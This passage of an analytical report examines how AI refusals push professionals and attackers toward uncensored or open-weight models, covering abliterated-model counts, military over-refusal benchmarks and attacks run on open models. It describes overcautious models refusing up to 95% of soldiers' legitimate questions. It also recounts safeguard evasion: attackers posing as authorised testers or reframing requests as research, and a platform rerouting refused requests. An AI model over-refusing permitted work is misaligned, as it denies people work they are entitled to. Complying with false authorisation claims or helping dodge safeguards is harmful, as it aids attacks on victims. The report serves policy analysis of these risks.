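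| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face listed as abliterated | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repositories that a language model linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |

The three totals can't be compared directly because each source counted something different. Most of the models in the 10a Labs total are copies. It includes 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 versions compressed to run on ordinary computers.

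Within each source, though, the trend is upward. Sokhansanj found that growth was fastest in the second half of 2024 and had slowed by the summer of 2025. In November 2025, people began using a free tool that reduced the alteration to a single command. According to 10a Labs, publishers released about 89 original uncensored models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. One account used it on models from 72 base families in 79 days. At that speed, the number of models can grow even if no more people want them.

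### How they behaved in tests

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests, such as one for a phishing script. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered models with 19.2%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

An earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported 74.1% and 18.8%. The figures changed because the later version used a different language model, GPT-5, to grade the replies. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand. The first model's grades matched 89.0% of those labels and GPT-5's matched 99.7%, so the later figures are more reliable.

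The tests show that the alterations removed most of the safeguards, but that a model sold or labelled as uncensored may still refuse. They don't measure how useful the models are for legitimate work, because all 50 requests were meant to be harmful and the grader judged whether a model had complied, not whether its answer was correct. Sokhansanj nevertheless concludes that altered models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks.

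### Why downloads don't identify professionals

Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 repositories, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The total can overstate the number of users, because a person who rents a new server each week may download the same model each time, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. It can also understate use, because some repositories hide their figures and people can share files directly.

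The figures don't show users' jobs or reasons. Once a model runs on someone's own computer, its developer can't see the requests either. Michigan Public quotes two experts on legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, of the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, says law enforcement may use altered models to simulate attacks. Neither describes a particular professional who switched models after a refusal.

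These counts of uncensored models also leave out the best-documented switches, because neither Ng's team nor Hugging Face reported using an uncensored version of the open models they switched to. Their downloads would have been indistinguishable from other users'. The counts can therefore miss professionals who left a hosted model because of refusals, and they can also include hobbyists who were never refused.

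10a Labs got somewhat closer to actual use by examining GitHub, where programmers share code. It found 1,643 projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. 10a Labs classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with no category for legitimate projects. It counted software "designed for hacking" as malicious, so a tool for authorised penetration testing could have ended up in either group. A language model did this sorting too, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

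New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the new tool increased the supply of models, and around the time a popular program for running models locally made uncensored ones easy to install. This suggests that ease of installation affects use more than the number of available models does.

Some companies sell access to uncensored models that run on the companies' own computers. This was rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one such model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. 10a Labs has since found Venice.ai offering one for $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words). Uncensored models are therefore cheap to use, but the price doesn't show who is buying access to them.

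### Security models

Security practitioners are unusually direct about leaving the leading providers' models because of refusals. *Free Range LLMs*, a post from the AI and cybersecurity group TAICO, says the group tries other models because the leading ones "flatly refuse" to write test attack code or help assess the risk of an exploit. The group's interest in alternatives began with WhiteRabbitNeo, a family of uncensored open-weight models for attacking and defending networks.

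The post gives a motive for using WhiteRabbitNeo, but it doesn't describe a particular refusal or report what the group achieved with the model. Its writer also uses the leading commercial models "all the time", so the uncensored model seems to supplement them, much like the local model Hugging Face recommends keeping for emergencies.

In 2026, researchers reported that they could remove a large open-weight model's refusals on security topics while leaving its other refusals in place. A security team might prefer such a model to one that refuses nothing, but an attacker could use it just as easily.

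### Soldiers' questions

Soldiers have to ask about weapons, violence and terrorism, which general models are trained to treat cautiously. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models refuse such questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so has an interest in showing that general ones fall short.

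US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The researchers asked them for questions that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. The researchers then tested the questions on 31 general models and three of EdgeRunner's own, one of which they had altered to refuse less. The table shows some of the results.

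| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected or returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% |
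| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

Moving to an open-weight or specialised model doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, refused more often than the hosted GPT-5.2. EdgeRunner built its specialised 20B model by training gpt-oss-20b further on military material, and it refused almost as often as the original. EdgeRunner Medium, which was built from Mistral Small 3.2, refused about a third of the questions. For a professional choosing a specialised model, the base model may matter more than the specialist label.

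The refusal rates are probably far higher than soldiers would see in ordinary use, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about military law and found that refusals were rare. The highest rate it lists is 1.7%, or nine questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of those questions but 25.8% of the veterans'. The paper adds that refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

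FitzGerald and colleagues describe every question as a legitimate military one. Some refusals may still have been justified, because an answer about terrorist tactics could also help a terrorist. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private and offers audits only to US military personnel and civil servants, so most outsiders can't judge how dangerous the answers would be.

The scoring may also have missed some evasive answers. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then judged only the replies that contained one. A reply that changed the subject without using any of these phrases would have counted as an answer. The researchers tried three models as the judge, and these agreed at least 98.6% of the time, but the researchers haven't yet compared them with human readers.

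Refusals aren't the only reason for militaries to use specialised models. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents the model as able to run on devices cut off from any network, which a hosted model can't do. The paper lists measuring refusals among the company's next steps, so EdgeRunner had built a military model before measuring whether it would refuse soldiers.

### Medicine and fiction

In medicine, it is especially hard to tell whether professionals chose a model because of refusals or for other reasons. A hospital may choose a local model just to keep patient records on its own computers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on how terrorists might misuse AI, lists cost, privacy, regulatory compliance and control among the reasons organisations choose open models. A hospital's use of an open model is evidence of over-refusal only if its staff say a hosted model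 refused them.

For fiction, 10a Labs found 76 GitHub projects for sexual roleplay and 16 for sexual storytelling. These averaged 3.7 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and 10a Labs describes them as small personal or niche projects. Hosted models often restrict explicit material, so refusals could well explain why these developers chose uncensored ones. But the projects are categorised by what the software does, so we can't tell whether it serves working novelists or people chatting for fun. The comedians in the study by Mirowski's team had a professional reason to want fewer refusals, but none reported switching.

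### What removing refusals does to a model's abilities

A model that answers every question is of limited use if its answers get worse. To measure this, FitzGerald and colleagues altered EdgeRunner 20B to varying degrees and gave each version the veterans' questions, along with tests of military and general knowledge. Changes in test scores are relative to the unaltered model.

| Version of EdgeRunner 20B | Veterans' questions answered | Military test scores | General test scores |
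|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0% | – | – |
| Light alteration | 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| Moderate alteration | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Heavy alteration | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Heaviest alteration | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing the first two-thirds of the refusals did very little harm to the model. Going from 69.5% to 93.1% did much more, and beyond that the model became less capable and also answered fewer questions.

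The losses varied widely between subjects. One version answered 79.6% of the veterans' questions and lost 4.8% on the military tests overall. Its score fell by 16.2% on a test about the C-130, a transport aircraft, but hardly changed on one of the tests of combat medicine. When the researchers read the heavily altered models' mistakes, they found no clear pattern. The reasoning was as long as before but "simply wrong more often", so a user would have little warning of which answers to distrust.

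The researchers also tested an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that any professional could download. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, compared with 41.8% for the original. Its general scores were 12.3% lower on average, and it scored 27.8% lower on a set of very difficult science questions. These results are evidence against Sokhansanj's conclusion that users don't have to give up ability to get fewer refusals. The loss may be small for a carefully altered model, but a professional would need to test the particular file to find out.

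Even an unaltered open model may be weaker than the hosted model that refused. The Combating Terrorism Center cites a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, but it reached only step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5.

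### Hardware and unverified files

The most common uncensored models are small. Sokhansanj found that the most frequent size was about 8 billion parameters and the most frequent storage requirement was 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card, so a freelance tester could run one at home. GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face used, has about 90 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Someone who downloads a small uncensored model after reading about Hugging Face's success is therefore getting a very different model. It may comply just as readily, but Sokhansanj's tests give no reason to think that it knows as much.

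Users also have to trust the model files. TAICO compares running a model to running software from a stranger and warns that a model may contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that its publisher can trigger. It says testing tools can increase a user's confidence but can't rule out tampering. Security teams have particular reason to worry because they might give the model client logs, passwords or permission to run commands.

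The person who alters a model is often not the one who compresses it for download. 10a Labs found that only 24% of those who alter models also distribute compressed versions, and that three accounts produced 52% of all compressed versions. A professional may therefore have to trust two strangers, as well as the company that trained the original. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 compressed models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files. A firm that relied on one of those files may no longer be able to show a client where it came from.

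TAICO suggests that a team wanting a trustworthy uncensored model will probably have to train its own from an existing open one. This can fail, as it did for EdgeRunner, whose 20B model kept nearly all the refusals of the model it started from. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military needs a model whose later training never included the unwanted refusals, though they would keep other safeguards, such as those against unlawful impersonation. Few organisations outside government could afford to train a model this way.

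### Working without a provider

The Combating Terrorism Center points out that an uncensored model on private hardware has no account, no log and no provider that can withdraw access. Criminals also value this, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines their use of the same uncensored models. For professionals, running a model this way keeps client data private and prevents a provider from suddenly tightening the model's safeguards.

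It also means no provider will notice if an employee misuses the model or an intruder gets into it. The organisation has to keep its own logs and have somebody read them. A penetration-testing firm may need those logs anyway to prove to a client that it stayed within the agreed limits.

An uncensored model is also less likely to object when the user makes a mistake. For example, the EdgeRunner study included a second set of 1,047 military questions written by a language model. Many were unanswerable because they used invented terms or left out essential details. One was about the weaknesses of an aircraft carrier's electronic-warfare equipment but didn't name the carrier.

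The unaltered EdgeRunner 20B refused 95.3% of these questions on safety grounds. The moderately altered version answered 76.0%, and none of its responses reported a lack of information, compared with 12.1% of those from Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The researchers didn't count the unanswerable questions or check the answers, so the number of fabrications is unknown. But at least some of the safety refusals had incidentally prevented the model from making up answers.

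Altered models can also encourage bad ideas. Hunter told NPR that some of them respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm. A professional is unlikely to ask for that, but a security tester might propose testing a system the client never agreed to include. A hosted model can't see the contract, so it wouldn't reliably catch the error either, but it might refuse or ask about permission, which would give the tester a reason to check.

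## Where refused attackers go

Criminals and spies can download the same open-weight models that Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team used. A refusal prevents very little if the attacker gets equally good help from one of these models within the hour, but it prevents a good deal if the attacker gives up or makes do with something much worse. Most of the evidence on what refused attackers do comes from security companies that find attackers' records and from AI providers that watch their own platforms.

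### Attacks that used open-weight models

The largest documented case became public on 29 October 2026, in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked espionage group. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out break-ins, and ran it mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX server directed attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, reports more than 200 targets. They included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American semiconductor and defence firms.

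How many of these attacks succeeded is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told another outlet that the group had compromised about 140, but that figure includes targets where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) notes that, in the accounts it reviewed, no government or victim has publicly confirmed the findings.

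The case shows that a state-linked group can run a large campaign mainly on DeepSeek, but it provides little evidence about refusals. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that the attackers used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. There is no report that an American model had refused Vapor Panda first, and the group may have chosen DeepSeek for its price or because Anthropic doesn't serve users in China.

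It is also unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines. If it used DeepSeek's hosted service, the company could have seen the activity and cut it off. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, accuses DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude. Nothing suggests this happened in the Vapor Panda campaign. But if the accusation is right, a record that an attacker used "DeepSeek" doesn't prove that an open-weight model handled the requests.

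A smaller campaign may be a better example of attackers running their own model. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking hackers who attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The article says a language model was running on the server from which they controlled the attack. If the model itself ran there, it was probably open-weight, because the leading closed models aren't available for private servers. The attackers took over administrator accounts three to four days after installing their AI agent.

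Attackers can also use an open-weight model hosted on someone else's computers, though the hosting company can still close the account. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists malware from the Russian group Fancy Bear that uses AI to find and collect information. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* reports that the malware sent its requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face.

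### Attackers who stay with hosted models

Many attackers don't need to go elsewhere. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Most of the time, the hackers said they had permission and the model complied.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) sums up the Talos study as showing that hackers mostly use closed models, but the way Talos collected its evidence makes that conclusion unreliable. The logs came from machines running applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so Talos was bound to find people who used hosted models. It was less likely to find hackers who ran open models in other software.

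CrowdStrike found a similar pattern by examining attackers' servers, a method that should be less biased towards one type of model. Bot Mutiny, relaying a WIRED report, says CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. They worked in Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, and a mix of Spanish and English. All four largely used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, and they often got past the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. The sample is small, however, and all four groups had carelessly left their servers open to the public.

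Posing as a defender therefore seems common, but these accounts describe its frequency only with phrases such as "often" and "most of the time". State-backed groups do it too. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* quotes Anthropic's description of an espionage campaign whose operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, as honest testers also do.

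The trade in criminal AI also depends heavily on mainstream companies. According to ThreatDown (2026), a security vendor's report, most products sold as criminal AI are jailbroken mainstream models, resold access to legitimate services, or frauds whose sellers take the buyer's money and disappear. Models that criminals trained from scratch are extremely rare. SecDev's *The New Attack Surface* reports growing evidence that the more capable groups skip these products and jailbreak commercial models themselves or run open ones locally. Alger (2026) reports a count of 6,644 openly published models with labels such as "uncensored".

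Some attackers steal access instead. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen access keys. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. These cases suggest that attackers think leading hosted models are worth some trouble to obtain. But stolen keys also appeal to attackers because the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name.

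### What refused users did next

Anthropic and Talos describe several people and organisations that did run into a refusal or a safeguard.

| Who | What they did next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking hacker looking for flaws in Telegram apps | Switched to an uncensored model | Broke into apps and copied data on more than 1,300 users |
| Platform that resold AI access to life scientists | Sent the requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models | Resumed work within days of a ban |
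| Researcher working on avian influenza | Used older, weaker Claude models | Got mostly clerical help, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu), the developer of GLM | Gave up on Fable and used Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model | Collected answers to hacking exercises before releasing GLM 5.3 |
| Operator of a network for flooding websites with traffic | Kept arguing with the same model | Already had a basic version of the tool |
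| Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Changed the request from naming people as militants to citing anonymous sources | Carried on until Anthropic removed the account |

The Telegram case is the clearest example of a malicious user switching models because one refused. Talos says the hacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade the first model, whereas the uncensored one did the work quickly. The refusal delayed the hacker but didn't protect the apps' users.

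The reselling platform had built a system much like the gateway that Talos proposes for defenders. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026 after blocking help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform already had a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After the ban, its developer added a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the job as reducing over-refusal. Anthropic says the platform's users were working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm, so the case shows how easily refused work can move to another model, but not that an attacker benefited.

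The influenza case is better news for safeguards. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers kept the high-risk work off its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave much less help than the stronger ones would have. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and it could not have known whether the researcher was also getting expert advice from another company's model.

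Z.ai's switch could affect many other people. The company was trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards made the attempt fail, and that Z.ai's employees moved to the other models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. One American company's refusal was therefore of limited use while another's model would still answer. Distillation passes on abilities without the original safeguards, and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 as an open-weight model in August, so anyone who downloads it may benefit. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs.

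These cases can't show what share of refused attackers leave. Anthropic learned about the reselling platform's fallback partly because its developer was still using Claude. If a criminal downloads a model after one refusal, the provider has a record of only the refused request and can't distinguish that person from someone who gave up.

Counts of banned accounts don't solve the problem, because one organisation can control thousands of them. Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were novel or notable, so adding up their bans wouldn't give a rate of misuse.

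Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models, although attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The safeguards may have pushed attackers towards weaker models. Limited access may also explain the difference, because Fable was open to the public for only about two months of the period and few people could use Mythos.

### How good the alternative is

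In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. That would put them roughly level with the best closed models of December 2025 to March 2026.

Help of that quality is enough for some serious attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-backed group using Claude for largely autonomous attacks. If the institute's estimate is right, a group could probably have repeated that campaign with an open model in the summer of 2026. Vapor Panda's campaign a few months later is consistent with that.

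The gap matters more for difficult work. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack that the best American models nearly finished. An attacker who gets halfway into a network may gain nothing, so a lag of a few months can still decide whether an attack succeeds.

Open models also differ in how often they refuse. In a 2026 evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, GLM 5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks. An attacker who downloads it may not need an uncensored version. The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face's investigators would also help an intruder. But a model can attempt a task and get it wrong, and SaferAI's refusal result doesn't measure that.

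The institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months can't be applied to biology. A model that writes an exploit can run it on a test machine, see within minutes whether it works, and correct its mistakes. A biological procedure takes a laboratory, materials, practical skill and often weeks of work, so a model can't check its advice in the same way. Developers also train their models intensively on code, and progress in coding doesn't necessarily bring equal progress in virology. The gap in biology could be wider or narrower than in security. Even for its own recent models, Anthropic says the evidence no longer rules out meaningful help with dangerous research, but this doesn't measure how much they help.

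Terrorism covers a wider range of requests, from explosives to keeping communications secret. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It asked single questions, with no jailbreaks or second attempts, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they gave a warning and then supplied the content. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

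Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61%. At that rate, an extremist refused by one model could still find help by trying a few ordinary models.

The extremist might not even have to switch models. When the researchers changed the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research, without changing the technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Closed models were not always safer than open ones. Claude and Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. However, the pilot included only four closed models.

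Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum, because real users can ask again. But the 27 models it tested ranged from small ones to the largest, and help from a small model may be less accurate. It reports that 15 of them produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, though one such answer doesn't show that a model could reliably guide an attack.

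### Chinese developers become more cautious

For most of 2026, an attacker could expect the free alternatives to keep improving. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers was therefore unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious users elsewhere.

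Stoica's argument depends on developers elsewhere continuing to release such models, and that became less certain in the autumn. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg in November 2026, describe several changes:

- Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it.
- Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so nobody can download the full version.

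In October, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that the government considers "world-leading". The ban was still a proposal when Ding and Anderson wrote, and the companies may have had other motives. Alibaba, for example, can charge for every use of a model that it keeps on its own computers.

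An export ban would do little about Chinese state hackers. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view may want to keep the models from foreigners but let its own agencies keep using them. Groups such as Vapor Panda could then retain access while criminals in other countries lost it.

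If the developer of a downloadable model reduces its offensive abilities by training it to refuse, the knowledge is still there, and somebody can publish an uncensored version. Leaving material on attacks out of the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker would have to train the model on what it never learned, which takes more skill and money than removing refusals. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving out such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but isn't perfect. Independent testers also need to check the reductions, since a developer facing an export ban has a reason to describe its model as harmless.

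### Models already downloaded

None of this affects the copies people already have. An open model's weights are ordinary files, and a developer that deletes them from its website can't delete them from anyone else's computer. iTnews reports that ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek's earlier models will likewise remain available from people who saved them.

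Old models can become more dangerous. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which gives it tools and lets it act on its own. Improving that software makes every compatible model more useful to an attacker, including those released a year earlier. The models' knowledge will gradually go out of date, but an attacker can supply details of newly discovered flaws.

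If developers released fewer strong hacking models, attackers would therefore gain new abilities more slowly but keep those they already have. The gap of 4 to 7 months would probably widen if Chinese developers stopped releasing such models and nobody took their place. Attackers who wanted the latest abilities would have to rely more on stolen keys and false claims of permission, which give providers some chance of catching them.

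Some defenders would be affected more than others. Ding and Anderson report that the new Chinese models are better at defensive work, so an incident responder with a log to analyse might lose nothing. A penetration tester needs working exploits, and the developers are cutting the models' ability to produce them, so the tester would fall behind along with the criminals. Law-abiding testers won't steal a key, so vetted access would be their main route to a strong model.

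If providers approve legitimate testers quickly, narrower supply could favour defenders, because attackers should find it harder to pass the checks. But Anthropic's scheme doesn't cover exploit work by independent researchers, and Foerster says academics who study offensive abilities also find it much harder to get special access. Unless vetted access expands, these researchers would be left with ageing open models while the best-resourced attackers looked for ways into newer models.

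## How displacement changes the net safety value of a refusal

A refusal makes people safer if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm and trouble it causes. Displacement affects both, because attackers and professionals can take a refused request to another model.

### The cases side by side

In October 2026, the team behind OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, ran into refusals while under attack. SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean summary of an Axios story, says the attack lasted 48 hours and exposed some customers' access keys for AI services. According to OpenCode's co-creator Dax Raad, leading models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse once the team reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode then gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI scheme that gives verified defenders a less restricted model. Raad described the refusals on 18 October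 and Axios reported the access on 20 October, so approval probably took a few days at most. OpenAI had its own reason to hurry, since the exposed keys included some for its services.

Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed vulnerabilities, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that his colleagues use leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering. They search for bugs and write exploits on local models. A provider can therefore keep a customer but lose the riskiest part of their work to local models.

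| Who | What they did | How good the substitute was | What it cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, investigating a break-in | Ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines | Good enough to finish the analysis | At most three or four days, plus powerful hardware | Good: a detailed first-hand account, and OpenAI confirms the use of open models |
| Andrew Ng's team, reviewing its own software | Used two open-weight Chinese models | Good enough to make progress, but the team published no findings | Probably little, because its software works with any model | Fair: first-hand, but from a promoter of open models |
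| OpenCode, during an attack | Got vetted access from OpenAI | Not reported | Some delay, length unknown | Fair: the co-creator's posts, relayed by the press |
| Crowdfense, developing exploits | Used local models for that work | Not reported | Not reported | Weak: no particular refusal, and secrecy is another motive |
| ChatGPT user seeking support | Moved to Gemini | Shallower, but of some help | Less depth | Weak: one person's recollection |
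| Hacker attacking Telegram apps | Switched to an uncensored model | Good enough to copy data on over 1,300 users | Time spent arguing with the first model | Good: the hacker's own logs |
| Researcher working on avian influenza | Used weaker Claude models | Mostly clerical help | Most of the expert help | Fair: Anthropic's estimate of its own safeguards |

Most of these people found an adequate substitute, but people in general probably do so less often, because accounts of switching models leave out professionals who gave up after a refusal, and investigations of break-ins leave out attackers who gave up.

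### A formula for the value of refusing

Suppose that a provider refuses a certain kind of request from everyone. The average value of each refusal, compared with answering, is:

V = m[H(1 − a) − L] − (1 − m)[B(1 − p) + c]

- m is the share of the requests that come from malicious users.
- H is the harm that answering a malicious user would add.
- a is the attackers' recovery rate, the share of the help they wanted that they get elsewhere.
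- L is the value of the monitoring that the provider loses when attackers leave.
- B is the benefit that a professional would get from an answer.
- p is the professionals' recovery rate.
- c is the cost of switching, including harm to others.

The provider should refuse when V is positive. The term c should include harm to others, because a professional's delay can hurt people who never used the model. For example, if an investigator loses a day finding a substitute, a customer's stolen password may work for a day longer. Help that an attacker gets by rewording the request should also count towards a, since the victim suffers the same harm whichever model gave the help.

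The numbers in this example are invented. A provider refuses 1,000 requests, of which 1% are malicious and the rest come from professionals. Answering a malicious request would add 1,000 units of harm, and answering a professional's request would bring 5 units of benefit. Professionals recover 80% of that benefit elsewhere but lose 1 unit per request by switching, and no monitoring is lost. Professionals therefore lose 990 × (5 × 0.2 + 1) = 1,980 units from the refusals.

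If attackers get 20% of the refused help elsewhere, refusing the 10 malicious requests prevents 8,000 units of harm, for a net gain of 6,020. If they get 90% elsewhere, refusing prevents only 1,000 units, for a net loss of 980. Refusing breaks even when attackers get about 80% of the help elsewhere.

The next table changes the professionals' recovery rate and keeps everything else the same.

| Professionals recover | Net value if attackers recover 20% | Net value if attackers recover 90% |
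|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,060 | −4,940 |
| 80% | 6,020 | −980 |
| Everything | 7,010 | 10 |

A refusal does less harm when the professional it blocks can switch successfully to another model, and it loses its safety benefit only when attackers can do the same. Commentators often treat a professional's move to an open model as proof that refusals failed, and *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, tells the Hugging Face story this way. But Hugging Face's success with GLM 5.2 counts against refusals mainly because an attacker could download the same model.

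The two recovery rates will often rise together, because a better open model helps both groups. If both groups recovered everything, refusing would prevent no harm and only make people switch, a loss of 990 units in the example.

Professionals may also switch models when it would be better overall if they didn't. Suppose that switching takes a tester half a unit of effort and recovers 4 units of benefit, but exposes clients to 5 units of risk because the model file might contain a backdoor. Switching looks worthwhile to the tester, even though the effort and risk total 5.5 units.

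The value of monitoring is harder to estimate. A provider that can see an attacker at work may be able to warn victims and ban the account, and it loses that chance if the attacker moves to a private machine. If L were 100 units per malicious request, the loss at a 90% recovery rate would rise from 980 to 1,980.

But a provider loses little if it wasn't catching the attacker anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare column, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker softened the wording, insisted that he had authorisation and got what he wanted. Researchers at OALABS learned his name from a CV he had edited on the hacked computer he used for his attacks. Uren doesn't report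 that either provider caught him.

### Severity, urgency and the capability gap

When an answer could do more harm, refusing can remain worthwhile even if attackers get more of the help elsewhere. If H is 10,000 instead of 1,000, refusing breaks even when attackers recover about 98% of the refused help. If H is 100, refusing does more harm than good even if they recover none of it, because it prevents at most 1,000 units of harm and causes a loss of 1,980.

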